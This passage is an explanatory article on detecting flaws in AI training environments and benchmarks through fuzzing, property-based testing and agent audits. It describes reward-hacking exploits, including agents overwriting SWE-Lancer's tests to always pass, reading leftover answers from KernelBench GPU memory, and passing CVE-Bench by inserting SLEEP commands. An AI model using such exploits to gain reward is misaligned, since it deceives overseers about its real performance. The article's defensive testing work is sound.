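# Finding flaws in AI test environments by fuzzing, property testing and adversarial agents

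## Environments, their designers' models, and the flaws between them

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, takes an action, and observes the result. Developers train and test agents in purpose-built software called environments, such as physics simulators, games, copies of websites, and code repositories with tests attached. An environment contains the world in which the agent acts and the code that scores the agent. Like other software, it contains mistakes.

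Agents run into those mistakes and sometimes score higher by exploiting them. A learning agent tries many actions and repeats those that score well, so exploiting a scoring error can become its main strategy. An agent built on a language model can read files and run commands, and may find the same error in a single attempt. Researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking. People interviewed by the research group Epoch AI about training environments for language models named it as a top concern.

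Several of the automatic methods that software engineers have long used to find bugs also apply to AI test environments. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or altered inputs. Property-based testing takes a rule that should always hold and generates cases that might break it. Differential testing runs two implementations of the same thing and compares the results. AI researchers have added agents that are rewarded for finding bugs and exploits, or instructed to find them. The hope is to catch mistakes in an environment before anyone trains on it or publishes a score from it.

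### The parts of an environment

In an invented environment, an agent controls a courier on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The environment's state consists of the courier's position, the locations of five parcels, and the number of steps so far. At each step, the agent chooses one of six actions: four moves, pick up, and drop. A transition rule computes the next state from the current state and the action. One interior cell is the depot. Dropping a parcel there delivers it, and each delivery earns one point of reward. The code that calculates the reward is called the grader. An episode, meaning one complete run, ends after 200 steps.

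In symbols, if *s* is the state, *a* the action and *r* the reward at step *t*, with *T* for the transition rule and *R* for the grader:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),  *r*ₜ = *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁),  score = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₂₀₀

The designers want each parcel to count once, so they intend the highest score to be five. Even this toy environment has too many possible arrangements to check by hand. The courier can stand in 100 places, and each parcel has 101 possibilities (one of the 99 ordinary cells, the courier's hands, or delivered), which makes 100 × 101⁵, or about a trillion, arrangements, even without counting the steps.

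Environments in use have the same parts. In Hopper, a standard exercise for learning algorithms, the agent controls a simulated one-legged robot. The state consists of the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, and the MuJoCo physics engine supplies the transition rule. According to documentation from the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Hopper, the reward includes a fixed amount for each time step in which the robot is "healthy" (roughly, still upright) and another amount for moving forward.

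For a language-model agent, the state may be a whole computer, the actions may be shell commands, and the transition rule may be whatever the operating system, web server and database do. The grader often runs only once, at the end. Epoch AI gives a unit test (a small program that checks a piece of code) and a second language model that judges the attempt against a rubric as two typical graders.

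An environment's designer has a model of what it does and what it should reward, which amounts to a second pair of functions, *T*\* and *R*\*. A flaw is a point where the running code departs from this model, so that *T* differs from *T*\* or *R* from *R*\*. An exploit is a way of acting that uses a flaw to collect reward under *R* without doing the work that *R*\* is supposed to reward.

*T*\* and *R*\* exist mostly in people's heads. Documentation records some of the designer's model, and a reference solution, meaning a known correct answer to a task, records a bit more. A complete and correct version that a computer could run would be the environment without its flaws. Every search for flaws therefore works from a partial copy of the designer's model, and what it finds depends largely on which part it has.

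### Three kinds of flaw

Some flaws are in an environment's dynamics, meaning that the simulated world behaves wrongly regardless of what the grader does. The robot environments that run on MuJoCo date from 2016 and have been used in hundreds of academic papers, perhaps thousands. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation's announcement of their fifth version, lists a fix for a robot whose left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and whose right foot had 0.9, so agents had been learning to walk with one foot more slippery than the other. Comparisons between agents may well remain valid despite a flaw of this sort, since every agent walked on the same mismatched feet, but conclusions about walking are less reliable. MuJoCo's change log for 2025 also records an error in the physics engine itself, which miscalculated inverse dynamics, the forces that would produce a given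 motion, for models with a certain kind of inertia in their tendons.

Other flaws make the grader accept wrong work, and the same list of repairs includes two mild cases. The robot received the "healthy" reward on every step, even when it was unhealthy, which contradicted the documentation. A penalty for contact forces was always zero.

Graders for language-model agents have produced much larger errors. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring agents. One was τ-bench, in which the agent plays a customer-service clerk. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts them as solved if the database stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while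 an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time, passed 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite files in it without the password. It could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100%.

A gap in a test has the same effect, even without any cheating. One task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, concerns a plotting library that mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to *x* and *y*. The test covered only data in which both were missing on the same rows. Zhu and colleagues show a patch that removes the missing values from *x* and *y* separately and raises an error if the resulting lengths differ. It passes the test but fails when a value is missing from only one of them.

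Graders can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and in one mode the goal then moves to a new place. The code moved the goal before computing the reward, so the reward was always zero, even when the robot had reached the goal. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* date the repair to September 2023. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, had a grader that looked for particular elements on live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those pages broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section and made one leading agent's score on that section 28 percentage points too low.

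Programming tests also often reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of the tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses this finding, citing the audit as evidence of tests that accept wrong solutions.

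One benchmark can have both faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor, are broken. A pipeline of investigating agents with a human reviewer counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of software engineers counted 249. Some tasks had tests that required details missing from the task description, and others had tests that checked too little. The two reviews disagreed most about the tests that checked too little, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent pipeline for 4.1%. By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound task would stop near 70%, so roughly a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that models pass anyway. Either the tests for those tasks were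 too loose, or the models happened to match details that the description left out.

The two grader faults call for different searches. An attacker, meaning an agent that looks for reward without doing the work, has no reason to look for correct work that the grader rejects. Running the reference solution catches some of these wrongful rejections and would have exposed the flaw in AntMaze immediately. It doesn't catch an overly strict test, because the test's author wrote it to fit that solution. Finding that problem requires a different correct solution.

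Zhu and colleagues classify these cases differently. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity if the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Seven of their ten benchmarks failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. The boundaries between categories are unclear under either scheme. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench looks like a grader problem, but they classify it under task validity because the impossible tasks create the shortcut.

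### Four flaws in the courier's world

Suppose the courier environment contains four mistakes.

Flaw A is a crash. The designers set no limit on how much the courier can carry, but picking up a parcel while carrying three raises an error.

Flaw B duplicates parcels. When the courier drops a parcel in a corner of the grid, it lands on the ground, but a copy stays in the courier's hands. Both A and B are errors in the dynamics, although B can lead to undeserved points if the courier takes the copy to the depot.

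Flaw C is in a second implementation, which the designers wrote to make training faster. This version drops the reward for the last step, so its grader rejects some correct work. For example, a parcel that reaches the depot on step 200 earns a point in the original but nothing in the fast version.

Flaw D is the one a courier can exploit for a high score. A delivered parcel can be picked up at the depot and delivered again, and the grader awards a point each time. Picking up and dropping take one step each, so the courier can earn a point every two steps. A courier that makes its first delivery on step 20 has 180 steps left, enough for 90 more points, and finishes with 91, while the designers thought the maximum was five. Flaw D could count as wrong dynamics, since delivered parcels should be out of play, or as a grader that accepts wrong work, since no parcel should score twice. Fixing either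 the dynamics or the grader would stop it.

### Reaching a flaw and recognising it

An automated search for flaws has two parts. A generator produces behaviour, which can be random actions, altered recordings of earlier runs, or an agent's choices. An oracle, the standard term in software testing, checks whether anything went wrong in each run. The search finds a flaw only if the generator reaches it and the oracle detects it, and the four flaws place very different demands on the generator and the oracle.

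| Flaw | What the generator has to do | What the oracle has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A: crash at the fourth parcel | Collect three parcels without dropping any, then pick up another | Nothing about the task, since the program reports an error |
| B: copy in a corner | Carry a parcel to a corner and drop it | That the number of parcels stays at five |
| C: lost final reward | Deliver on exactly step 200 in the fast version | What that step should have paid, for instance from the original version |
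| D: repeated delivery | Pick up a delivered parcel and drop it again | That each parcel pays only once |

Flaw B occurs in the corners, which a skilled agent has no reason to visit because the depot is in the interior. Developers could watch skilled agents make deliveries for a very long time and never see it. An aimless agent is more likely to trigger the flaw, but nothing crashes when it does, so the event goes unnoticed without a count of the parcels. Flaw D is easy to reach after any delivery, but detecting it requires an oracle with the right rule, and the choice of rule changes how far the generator must go. An oracle that checks each parcel separately detects the flaw at the second payment for the same parcel, while one that only checks whether the total exceeds five doesn't detect it until the sixth point. Reaching that point after a single legitimate delivery takes ten more steps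 of picking up and dropping.

KernelBench asks agents to write fast routines for graphics processors. Its grader runs each routine on random inputs and compares the output with that of a trusted implementation. This comparison is a reasonable oracle, but the input generator varied only the numbers in the input arrays, never their shapes or memory layout, so routines that would break on other shapes passed.

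For some of the tasks, random numbers of this kind could not have exposed an error. One task asks for the mean of a softmax, a function that rescales *n* numbers so that they add up to one. The mean is 1/*n* whatever the input, so a routine that ignores its input and returns 1/*n* always passes. Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in a sample of routines and write test cases for them. They checked the cases by hand, ran them on a large published collection, and found that the original grader had overstated the share of correct routines by 31 percentage points.

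An oracle is harder to find when the grader itself is being tested, because the search needs a better judge than the grader, and designers who had one would presumably have used it. One way around this is to test behaviour whose correct score is obvious beforehand. An agent that does nothing should score zero, so if it passes a task, something is wrong with the task. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers publish the scores of such trivial agents. The automated audit by Wang and colleagues extends this reasoning to agents that take many actions but don't attempt the task. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving a task.

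### What the flaws did to a measure of hacking skill

The clearest evidence of how much a flaw can distort a score comes from designers who measured the same benchmark before and after a repair. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests offensive cyber skill using 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known security holes.) The agent is given a working copy of the vulnerable application and must achieve any one of eight goals, which include taking the site down, stealing a secret database table, logging in as administrator, and making the web server send a request to a forbidden address. It gets the published summary of the vulnerability in the "one-day" setting and no description in the harder "zero-day" setting.

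The grader can't detect a break-in directly, so it checks for traces of one: whether the front page still loads, whether a certain file exists, whether the contents of a database table have changed, and when the administrator last logged in. There is a flaw wherever one of these traces can appear without an attack, or an attack can happen without leaving the trace. The designers acknowledged from the start that the grader would miss some attacks, because an agent gets no credit for harm outside the eight goals.

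In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe two main repairs. One concerned time-based SQL injection, a technique for reading a database that shows the attacker no output. The attacker inserts an instruction such as "if the first letter of the password is *a*, wait five seconds" and times the reply. The grader checked the database's log for SLEEP, the command that causes the wait. But the log records the full text of a query, including parts that never run. If a query asks for a user who doesn't exist *and* for a pause, the first condition is false, so the database skips the second. An agent could therefore pass by putting SLEEP almost anywhere. The new grader requires data from a particular column of the database, which the agent can't produce without reading it. Success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points.

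The other repair made the server at the forbidden address accept traffic only from the web application. The grader checked whether anything had contacted that server, and the agent was on the same internal network, so before the repair it could pass by contacting the server directly instead of going through the application. After the repair, success rates fell by up to 10 points.

The designers found these two flaws in different ways. In pilot runs, an agent based on GPT-4o, which is not a strong reasoner, kept succeeding at a task that requires building a malicious web server. These runs served as the generator, since every one contained the forbidden-address flaw, but the grader marked them all as successes. The oracle was a group of people who thought the result was too good to be true and investigated. The designers found the loose check for SLEEP by comparing the grader's rule with a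 checklist of common weaknesses, which requires no runs but does require someone who knows how databases evaluate a condition.

The same release included smaller repairs. Two tasks had counted a failed login as successful, and another had left its administrator page open to anyone. The designers also removed a race condition in which the result depended on whether the web application or the grader finished starting first.

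*CyberEvolver* (2026), another team's paper on hacking agents that rewrite their own code, reports a similar race in the later version 2.1.0, where it had either remained or come back. The grader for the WordPress tasks could record the initial state before WordPress had finished setting up its database. As WordPress continued writing, the state stopped matching that record, and the grader credited the agent with an attack.

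Scores from the unrepaired version still circulate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, gives a score of 90% on version 1.0, for 34 of the 40 tasks in the zero-day setting. Two other agent systems from the same winter had reported scores of 20.5% and 25%, each under its own set-up. *CyberEvolver* lists all three scores but does not treat the 90% as comparable with results on version 2.1. The model was no doubt stronger than most, but the 90% doesn't show how many of its successes would pass the stricter grader.

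## Fuzzing with random and mutated inputs

A fuzzer runs a program on random or slightly altered inputs and watches for failures. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, notes that fuzzing needs no explicit specification of correct behaviour. That makes it a natural first way to look for flaws in an environment. Fuzzers usually look for crashes, which are wrong under almost any specification.

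The results are also easy to check. Hazimeh (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *To Infinity, and Beyond (Coverage)* that a fuzzer runs the program, so every fault it reports comes with an input that triggers it. Rerunning that input confirms the fault only if the program behaves the same way each time it gets the same input.

### The feedback loop

Most modern fuzzers use what happened in earlier runs to choose the next inputs. They repeat five steps:

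1. Take a seed, meaning a saved input, from a queue.
2. Mutate it by changing, inserting or deleting a piece.
3. Run the program on the result and record what the program did.
4. Check the oracle, and report the input if something went wrong.
5. If the run showed something new, add the input to the queue so that later mutations can build on it.

"Something new" usually means new code coverage, so the run executed code that no earlier run had. Fuzzers look for new coverage because a bug can't appear until the faulty code runs.

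The fifth step can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a flaw. In the courier environment, a fuzzer without feedback plays at random, choosing each of the six actions equally often. It will eventually find flaw A, the crash on picking up a fourth parcel, but slowly, because it tries to drop parcels as often as it tries to pick them up. Suppose that one attempt in 20 gets the courier from each load to the next. Going from empty hands to the crash takes four successes in a row, which would need about 20⁴, or 160,000, attempts. A fuzzer that saves its progress at each new load needs about 4 × 20, or 80, attempts.

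Random play also triggers flaw D, the repeated delivery, quite often. Whenever the courier stands at the depot with a delivered parcel, there is a 1 in 36 chance (1/6 × 1/6) that its next two actions are pick up and then drop, which makes the grader award another point. Nothing crashes, so the fuzzer discards the run as ordinary, even though it contains the most valuable exploit in the environment.

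### What to mutate

A fuzzer can alter an environment's initial state, such as where the parcels are, or the sequence of actions that follows. If the grader judges finished work, the fuzzer can also alter the submission.

Submissions are hard to generate at random because most random text fails before it reaches any interesting code. Hazimeh gives the example of a program that reads PNG images and expects a fixed sequence of eight bytes at the start, which random bytes match on average once in 2⁶⁴ attempts. A fuzzer for a programming task would do better to mutate a reference solution.

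Fuzzing initial states has a different problem, because many of the states a fuzzer can generate could never occur. For example, a fuzzer might start a courier with five parcels in its hands, even though picking up the fourth would have crashed the program. A failure from such a state may be irrelevant to an agent that starts from a normal reset. Action sequences avoid this problem because an agent could also reach any state they lead to, but they may need many steps to reach an unusual one.

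Randomly chosen states in a physics simulator are usually invalid. When Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, chose the joint angles of a robot arm at random, over 70% of the resulting states were plainly impossible, for instance with the robot's palm inside a hard surface. The physics engine Brax simulated them without a warning. Checking each state for validity would have required a different set of rules for every scene, so they started from a state known to be valid, applied varying forces, and saved the states along the way as seeds. An engine that obeys the laws of physics produces only valid states this way, so an invalid one means the engine has a bug.

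### Testing physics engines against physics

Physics engines rarely crash, so Xiao and colleagues based the oracle for their fuzzer, PhyFu, on the laws of mechanics. They tested Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Stanford's Nimble, and Taichi, which began at MIT. These engines have a forward simulation, which computes how a scene unfolds, and a backward simulation, which computes gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in the starting state would change the outcome. Learning algorithms use gradients to improve a robot's controls.

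A ball thrown downwards at speed *v* falls *vT* + ½*gT*² in *T* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so the gradient of the distance with respect to *v* is *T*. If *T* is two seconds, throwing the ball 0.1 metres per second faster puts it 0.2 metres lower. An engine can get the distance wrong, or compute it correctly but still get the gradient wrong.

PhyFu looks for both errors in one procedure. Let *f*(*s*) be the final state, meaning all positions and velocities, that the engine computes from the starting state *s* under fixed forces. The fuzzer adds a small random change Δ to a seed *s* and runs the engine from both starting points. It then adjusts Δ step by step, following the engine's own gradients, to shrink the distance between the two final states:

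*h*(Δ) = ‖*f*(*s* + Δ) − *f*(*s*)‖

If the gradients are right, *h* should approach zero, and the backward oracle reports an error if it doesn't. The forward oracle applies when the final states converge. Under the paper's assumptions, only one starting state can lead to a given final state, so Δ should have shrunk nearly to zero too. If two clearly different starting states lead to the same final state, the forward simulation is wrong.

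Each engine simulated balls bouncing between walls, plus one scene of its own: a robot arm in Brax, a ball-batting robot in Nimble, a snake of linked rods in Warp, and a jumping soft body in Taichi. In 192 hours of running time, PhyFu tested 10,000 inputs in each of these eight settings and found 5,932 that violated an oracle, or about 7% of the total. It used feedback from earlier tests to prioritize seeds far from those that had already passed, which typically raised the number of errors found by 30 to 40%. PhyFu also ran into 23 crashes in Taichi, and the latest version of Nimble crashed so persistently that the team had to test an older one.

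There are far fewer bugs than inputs. By the time of the paper, the engines' developers had helped trace seven bugs and fixed two. When several objects collided at once in Nimble, the engine applied each impulse twice, so velocities changed by double the correct amount. Brax registered contacts only at the end of each time step, although objects can touch at any moment within it. A user training an agent in Brax had independently discovered the same error after getting poor results. Taichi's compiler sometimes turned correct simulation code into incorrect gradient code, and Warp could set gradients to zero because of how it reused stored programs on the graphics processor.

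Some of the 5,932 may be false alarms. Xiao and colleagues put 341 in that category because these fitted no recognisable pattern of error. The team also set by hand how close two states must be to count as the same, adjusting the thresholds after inspecting trial runs.

The larger limitation is that the tests assume no friction or chaos. With friction, two pucks can start in different places at different speeds and slide to rest on the same spot. The forward oracle then fails, because two starts can share an ending without any bug. But legged robots need friction to walk, and grippers need it to hold anything. Such a test doesn't cover the walking robot that had one foot more slippery than the other, which the Farama Foundation repaired. It also doesn't cover many games. For example, if the courier stays put when it tries to walk off the grid, two starting cells can lead to the same final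 cell.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until the outcomes have little in common. Xiao and colleagues think chaos is easy to avoid in common uses, but this seems doubtful for the bouncing balls, because every collision between round bodies magnifies small differences in direction. The effect may be slight over a short run, but some of the errors reported in those scenes could come from this sensitivity rather than bugs.

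### Contact errors in current robot benchmarks

The contacts that PhyFu simplified can affect benchmark scores. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited five benchmarks for models that control robot arms. In one run on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, a model called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. Within one four-millisecond time step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out, and the benchmark records a failure by the model.

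The tool SimuGuard attaches to a benchmark and records every physics step. Its generator is the model's normal attempts at the tasks, with no mutation. Its oracle flags an object if, on contact, it starts moving faster than gravity or the robot could have moved it. For example, an object that falls 10 centimetres reaches about 1.4 metres per second, and SimuGuard would ignore speeds up to 1.5 times that, or 2.1 metres per second. Unlike PhyFu's forward oracle, this rule works when there is friction, but it covers only one symptom.

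On five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers, such an event occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures. Zhou and colleagues traced the cause to a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine under RoboTwin. PhysX mishandled very small triangles in the walls and calculated that the can and the basket overlapped by about two centimetres when they weren't touching. It then removed the overlap in one step, which threw the can out. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before, and no object flew out.

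When the team replayed the recorded actions with the ejection slowed down, 21 of the 40 failures with an ejection became successes, but 10 of the 19 successes with an ejection became failures. The model's score on the five tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%.

The part of the study closest to fuzzing was a stress test that used one bad run as a seed. The team took the can's position just before it was ejected, generated 300 resting positions near it, and simulated each without a robot. PhysX threw the can out in 91% of them, which showed that the fault was common in that region. MuJoCo, which removes overlaps more gradually, threw it out in 5%.

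RoboTwin had already been discarding evidence of the problem. Before it scores a model on a starting arrangement, it runs its own scripted demonstration and skips the arrangement if the demonstration fails. On the can task it had skipped 22 arrangements, and 16 of the failed demonstrations contained an ejection. Failures of a reference solution can reveal flaws like this, but only if someone investigates them.

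The audit also found that 650 of the 2,000 starting states stored in the LIBERO benchmark were invalid because objects were embedded in the floor or the table, up to 37.7 millimetres deep. MuJoCo pushed the objects out before the robot acted, and the tested model did about as well from these states (96.2%) as from the others (94.8%).

People need to check the events SimuGuard flags. Five robotics engineers agreed with 37 of 40 flags on the can task, but on two other benchmarks, only 26% (RoboLab) and 30% (RoboDojo) of the checked flags were real. Compared with PhyFu, the newer SimuGuard covers realistic scenes and measures how much the flaws distort scores, but it mostly examines states that a competent model already reaches.

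### Testing the policy instead of the environment

Much of what robotics researchers call fuzzing tests an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, rather than the environment. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing trained policies. The tool wraps an environment's reset and step functions so that a tester can change the starting state, alter physical parameters, or add noise to what the agent observes. In the paper's running example, an agent lands a spaceship. The tester might start it at a high altitude with little fuel, and the oracle checks whether it lands safely.

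Fuzzing the environment could use the same inputs with a different oracle. After doubling the gravity, the tester would check whether the ship falls as fast as it should, regardless of whether the agent lands it. The robot fuzzers in the survey mostly test policies. PHYS-FUZZ, for instance, looks for situations in which a navigating robot is likely to collide, and RVFuzzer alters the control parameters of robotic vehicles until they become unstable. These tests rely on the simulator being correct, so a policy tester who saw RoboTwin's can fly out of the basket would record it as a weakness of the policy.

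### Why code coverage misleads

Code coverage works well for a program that reads one input, produces an output, and stops. But an environment keeps its state from step to step, so the same line of code can have different consequences depending on what happened earlier. For example, the same code runs when the courier picks up its first parcel and its third. A fuzzer that counts only newly executed lines would not save the run in which the courier reached three parcels, so it would lose the progress that made flaw A easy to find in the calculation above.

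*Tango* (Hazimeh, Xu et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a maze. Suppose the fuzzer learns only whether its last move succeeded. If moving up works once, the fuzzer tries it more often and runs into walls elsewhere. A better approach is to return to each place it has reached, try every move it knows, and group the places that respond in the same way. In the paper's maze, this sorts the cells into 14 groups according to which moves are possible. Two distant corridors can end up in the same group. Looking more steps ahead would separate them but take more work.

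Tango does the same with software. It saves snapshots from which the program can resume, tries known inputs at each one, and groups the snapshots that respond alike. The team tested it mainly on network servers and on parsers, which are programs that read structured text. Grouping shrank the fuzzer's queue by about 86% on average, with reductions ranging from about 56% to over 99% depending on the program.

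From this, Hazimeh and colleagues conclude that fuzzers could be spending more than 86% of their time on duplicated work. They infer this figure from the length of the queue, which would be accurate for a fuzzer that visits every entry equally often, but many don't. Snapshots that look alike after one input may also differ later.

The direct comparison is more convincing. Fuzzers with and without the grouping reached similar code coverage, but those with grouping found more distinct states and two new bugs. In 20 further runs on one parser, the fuzzer with grouping triggered the bug 14 times and the plain version 4 times. Early on, when new snapshots arrive quickly, testing them against each other can take up most of the fuzzer's time.

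Explicit information about state can help even more. An earlier fuzzer, described in *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (2022), tracked the variables in which programs store their state. On average over eight programs, it exercised 34 times as many state transitions as the coverage-guided LibFuzzer. Tango finished the first level of the video game *Doom* within 30 minutes when it received the player's health, the ammunition, and the positions of the player and enemies.

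Designers of AI environments are well placed to supply such information because they usually know which variables matter. The courier's position and load have only 400 combinations (100 cells and loads of zero to three), so a fuzzer can aim to cover them all. Agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states use a learned version of the same idea. Whatever the feedback, a fuzzer makes discoveries less often over time, and estimates of what it has missed start from how often it still finds something new.

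Snapshots require a program that can return exactly to a saved state. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX can't do this once objects are touching, and the restored run drifts from the original by millimetres or centimetres. SimuGuard therefore replays each episode from the first step with the recorded motor commands. This reproduces the episode bit for bit but takes longer to reach states late in the episode.

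### Language models and logic errors

Better feedback helps a fuzzer reach more states, but it doesn't help the oracle recognise logic errors, such as flaw D. In a logic error, the program runs without any sign of a fault but does the wrong thing.

In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) had language-model agents look for logic errors in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Their system, AFuzz, uses reports of past bugs as seeds. An agent works out why a bug happened, suggests other places in the code where the same cause might produce a new one, and writes and runs a test program to check. AFuzz judges what is new by a list of the places and suspicions it has already examined, rather than by code coverage. It also chooses seeds with different causes, because bugs reported around the same time are often similar.

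In about a month, AFuzz used about 750 of 3,146 past reports as seeds and found 40 bugs. Three were duplicates, which leaves about one new bug for every 20 reports. Four of the bugs were security vulnerabilities that earned $35,000 in rewards. Fuzzers had already searched Google's browser code intensively, and Park and Yun argue from case studies that conventional tools would rarely find several of the bugs.

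This is fuzzing in a looser sense, because the agents run a small number of carefully chosen tests. The budget ran out with three quarters of the reports unread. Dividing the work among agents in four stages may not be essential, since a single agent that organised its own work did about as well.

JavaScript engines differ from training environments, and AFuzz needs past bugs to start from, which a new environment lacks. However, those bugs can come from a different program. Using its V8 reports as seeds, AFuzz found another 19 bugs, including one duplicate, in the JavaScript engines SpiderMonkey and JavaScriptCore. Reports of exploits in older environments might also serve as seeds for testing newer ones.

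### A fixed catalogue for graders

*envfuzz*, a small open-source project from May 2026 by the developer hinanohart, uses the name "fuzzing" for direct tests of graders. It is meant to run before an environment is published. It tries an honest correct answer, an honest wrong answer and no answer, then a catalogue of cheating strategies, and blocks publication if any strategy gains reward without doing the work. Some strategies stop early and collect credit for taking part. Others imitate the required format, pad the answer with keywords or extra text, or repeat information that the environment has revealed.

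Envfuzz runs a fixed catalogue of strategies and mutates nothing, despite its name. It classified all 12 of its test environments correctly, seven as exploitable and five as sound, but the developer made those environments to exercise these strategies. The project's tests don't yet cover real environments from end to end. According to the project's page, finding no exploit is only a sign that nothing in the catalogue worked, not a proof of safety. The catalogue has no strategy for collecting the same reward twice, which flaw D allows.

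## Property-based testing of invariants

A fuzzer can trigger flaw D, the repeated delivery, and still discard the run because nothing crashed. Property-based testing supplies the missing oracle. The tester writes a property, a statement that should be true of every run, and a program generates runs until one violates it or the budget runs out.

The tester claims that the property *P*(*r*) is true for every run *r* in *D*, the set of possible runs. A single counterexample refutes this claim, but a thousand passing runs don't prove it, because the next run might fail.

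### From a claim to a small counterexample

Property-based testing dates from 2000, when Koen Claessen and John Hughes published QuickCheck for Haskell. Hypothesis later made it popular in Python. With either tool, the tester writes the property and a generator that describes which inputs to try.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a faulty sorting function. The function takes the first number in a list, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts each part in the same way. Duplicates of the first number go in neither part, so the function loses them. The test checks two properties: the output is in order, and it contains the same numbers as the input.

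Suppose the generator produces the list 5, 2, 9, 2, 7. The function returns 2, 5, 7, 9, which is in order but one number short, so the second property fails. The tool then shrinks the counterexample. It deletes numbers or makes them smaller, reruns the test after each change, and keeps the change if the test still fails. Here it would end with the list 0, 0. A developer can easily see from that list that the function mishandles equal numbers.

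For an environment, the generated input is a starting state and a list of actions. In the courier's world, a natural property is that the parcels on the ground, in the courier's hands and delivered always add up to five. Random play will eventually carry a parcel to a corner and drop it there, which triggers flaw B and brings the count to six. The failing run may be more than a hundred steps long, with most steps unrelated to the flaw. If the tool can shrink the starting state as well as the actions, it reduces the run to two actions: the courier starts on a parcel in a corner, picks it up and drops it.

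Shrinking reruns the environment many times, so a tester should first check that the same input always produces the same run.

### Properties that suit most environments

Writing good properties is the hardest part of the method, but a few apply almost everywhere.

| Property | How to test it | A flaw it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Things don't appear or vanish | Count them after every step | The copied parcel in flaw B |
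| Same seed, same run | Give two copies the same seed and actions, and compare every output | A reset that produces different starting states from the same seed |
| Nothing leaks across resets | Play an episode, reset, and compare with a fresh copy | Correct answers left in memory by an earlier computation |
| Reward stays within bounds | Check each reward and the total | The 91 points in flaw D |
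| Doing nothing scores zero | Submit nothing, or take only actions with no effect | τ-bench's impossible airline tasks |
| The reference solution passes | Run it from many starting states | AntMaze's zero reward at the goal |

The leak in the table happened in KernelBench, the benchmark of GPU routines. According to Zhu and colleagues, KernelBench left correct answers in GPU memory, and an agent's routine could get them by reading outside its own part of that memory.

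Some of these properties need adjusting to the task. In Ant, a standard exercise with a four-legged robot, the Farama Foundation defines the reward as a fixed amount for staying healthy, plus a reward for moving forward, minus penalties for effort and contact forces. A robot that stands still is supposed to earn something, so the right property for Ant is that standing still earns the fixed amount and no more.

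Bounds are easy to write but often miss faults. In Pendulum, an agent swings a pole upright and holds it there. The best possible total reward is zero, and every mistake lowers the total. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced every reward with zero, so the training log showed a perfect score. The resulting agents actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. A check for rewards above zero would have missed this fault.

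### Comparing two runs when neither answer is known

Nobody knows in advance what a half-trained courier should score from a given starting layout. A metamorphic property avoids this problem by stating how two runs should be related. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*), which a tester can check without knowing the sine of any particular number. PhyFu's tests of physics engines similarly compare runs from neighbouring starting states.

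In the courier's world, changing the episode's time limit should not affect any reward earned within the limit. Testing this property exposes flaw C, the missing final reward in the fast version, without using the original version. For example, if a run has a delivery on step 37, the test reruns it with a limit of 37 steps. The delivery earned a point in the longer episode but earns nothing in the shorter one. The generator no longer has to produce a delivery on exactly step 200, which random play would rarely do.

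Symmetry provides another relation. If a robot's two legs are meant to be identical, swapping their positions and motor commands should produce the same motion with the legs swapped. This test would have exposed the walking robot with one foot more slippery than the other, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct friction or how the robot should walk.

Physics simulators rarely satisfy such relations exactly. The Farama Foundation notes that MuJoCo's behaviour changes slightly between versions because the order of arithmetic operations affects rounding. A tester therefore has to allow a small difference between runs and compare them over a short period, before contacts between simulated bodies magnify the difference.

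### What conformance checkers miss

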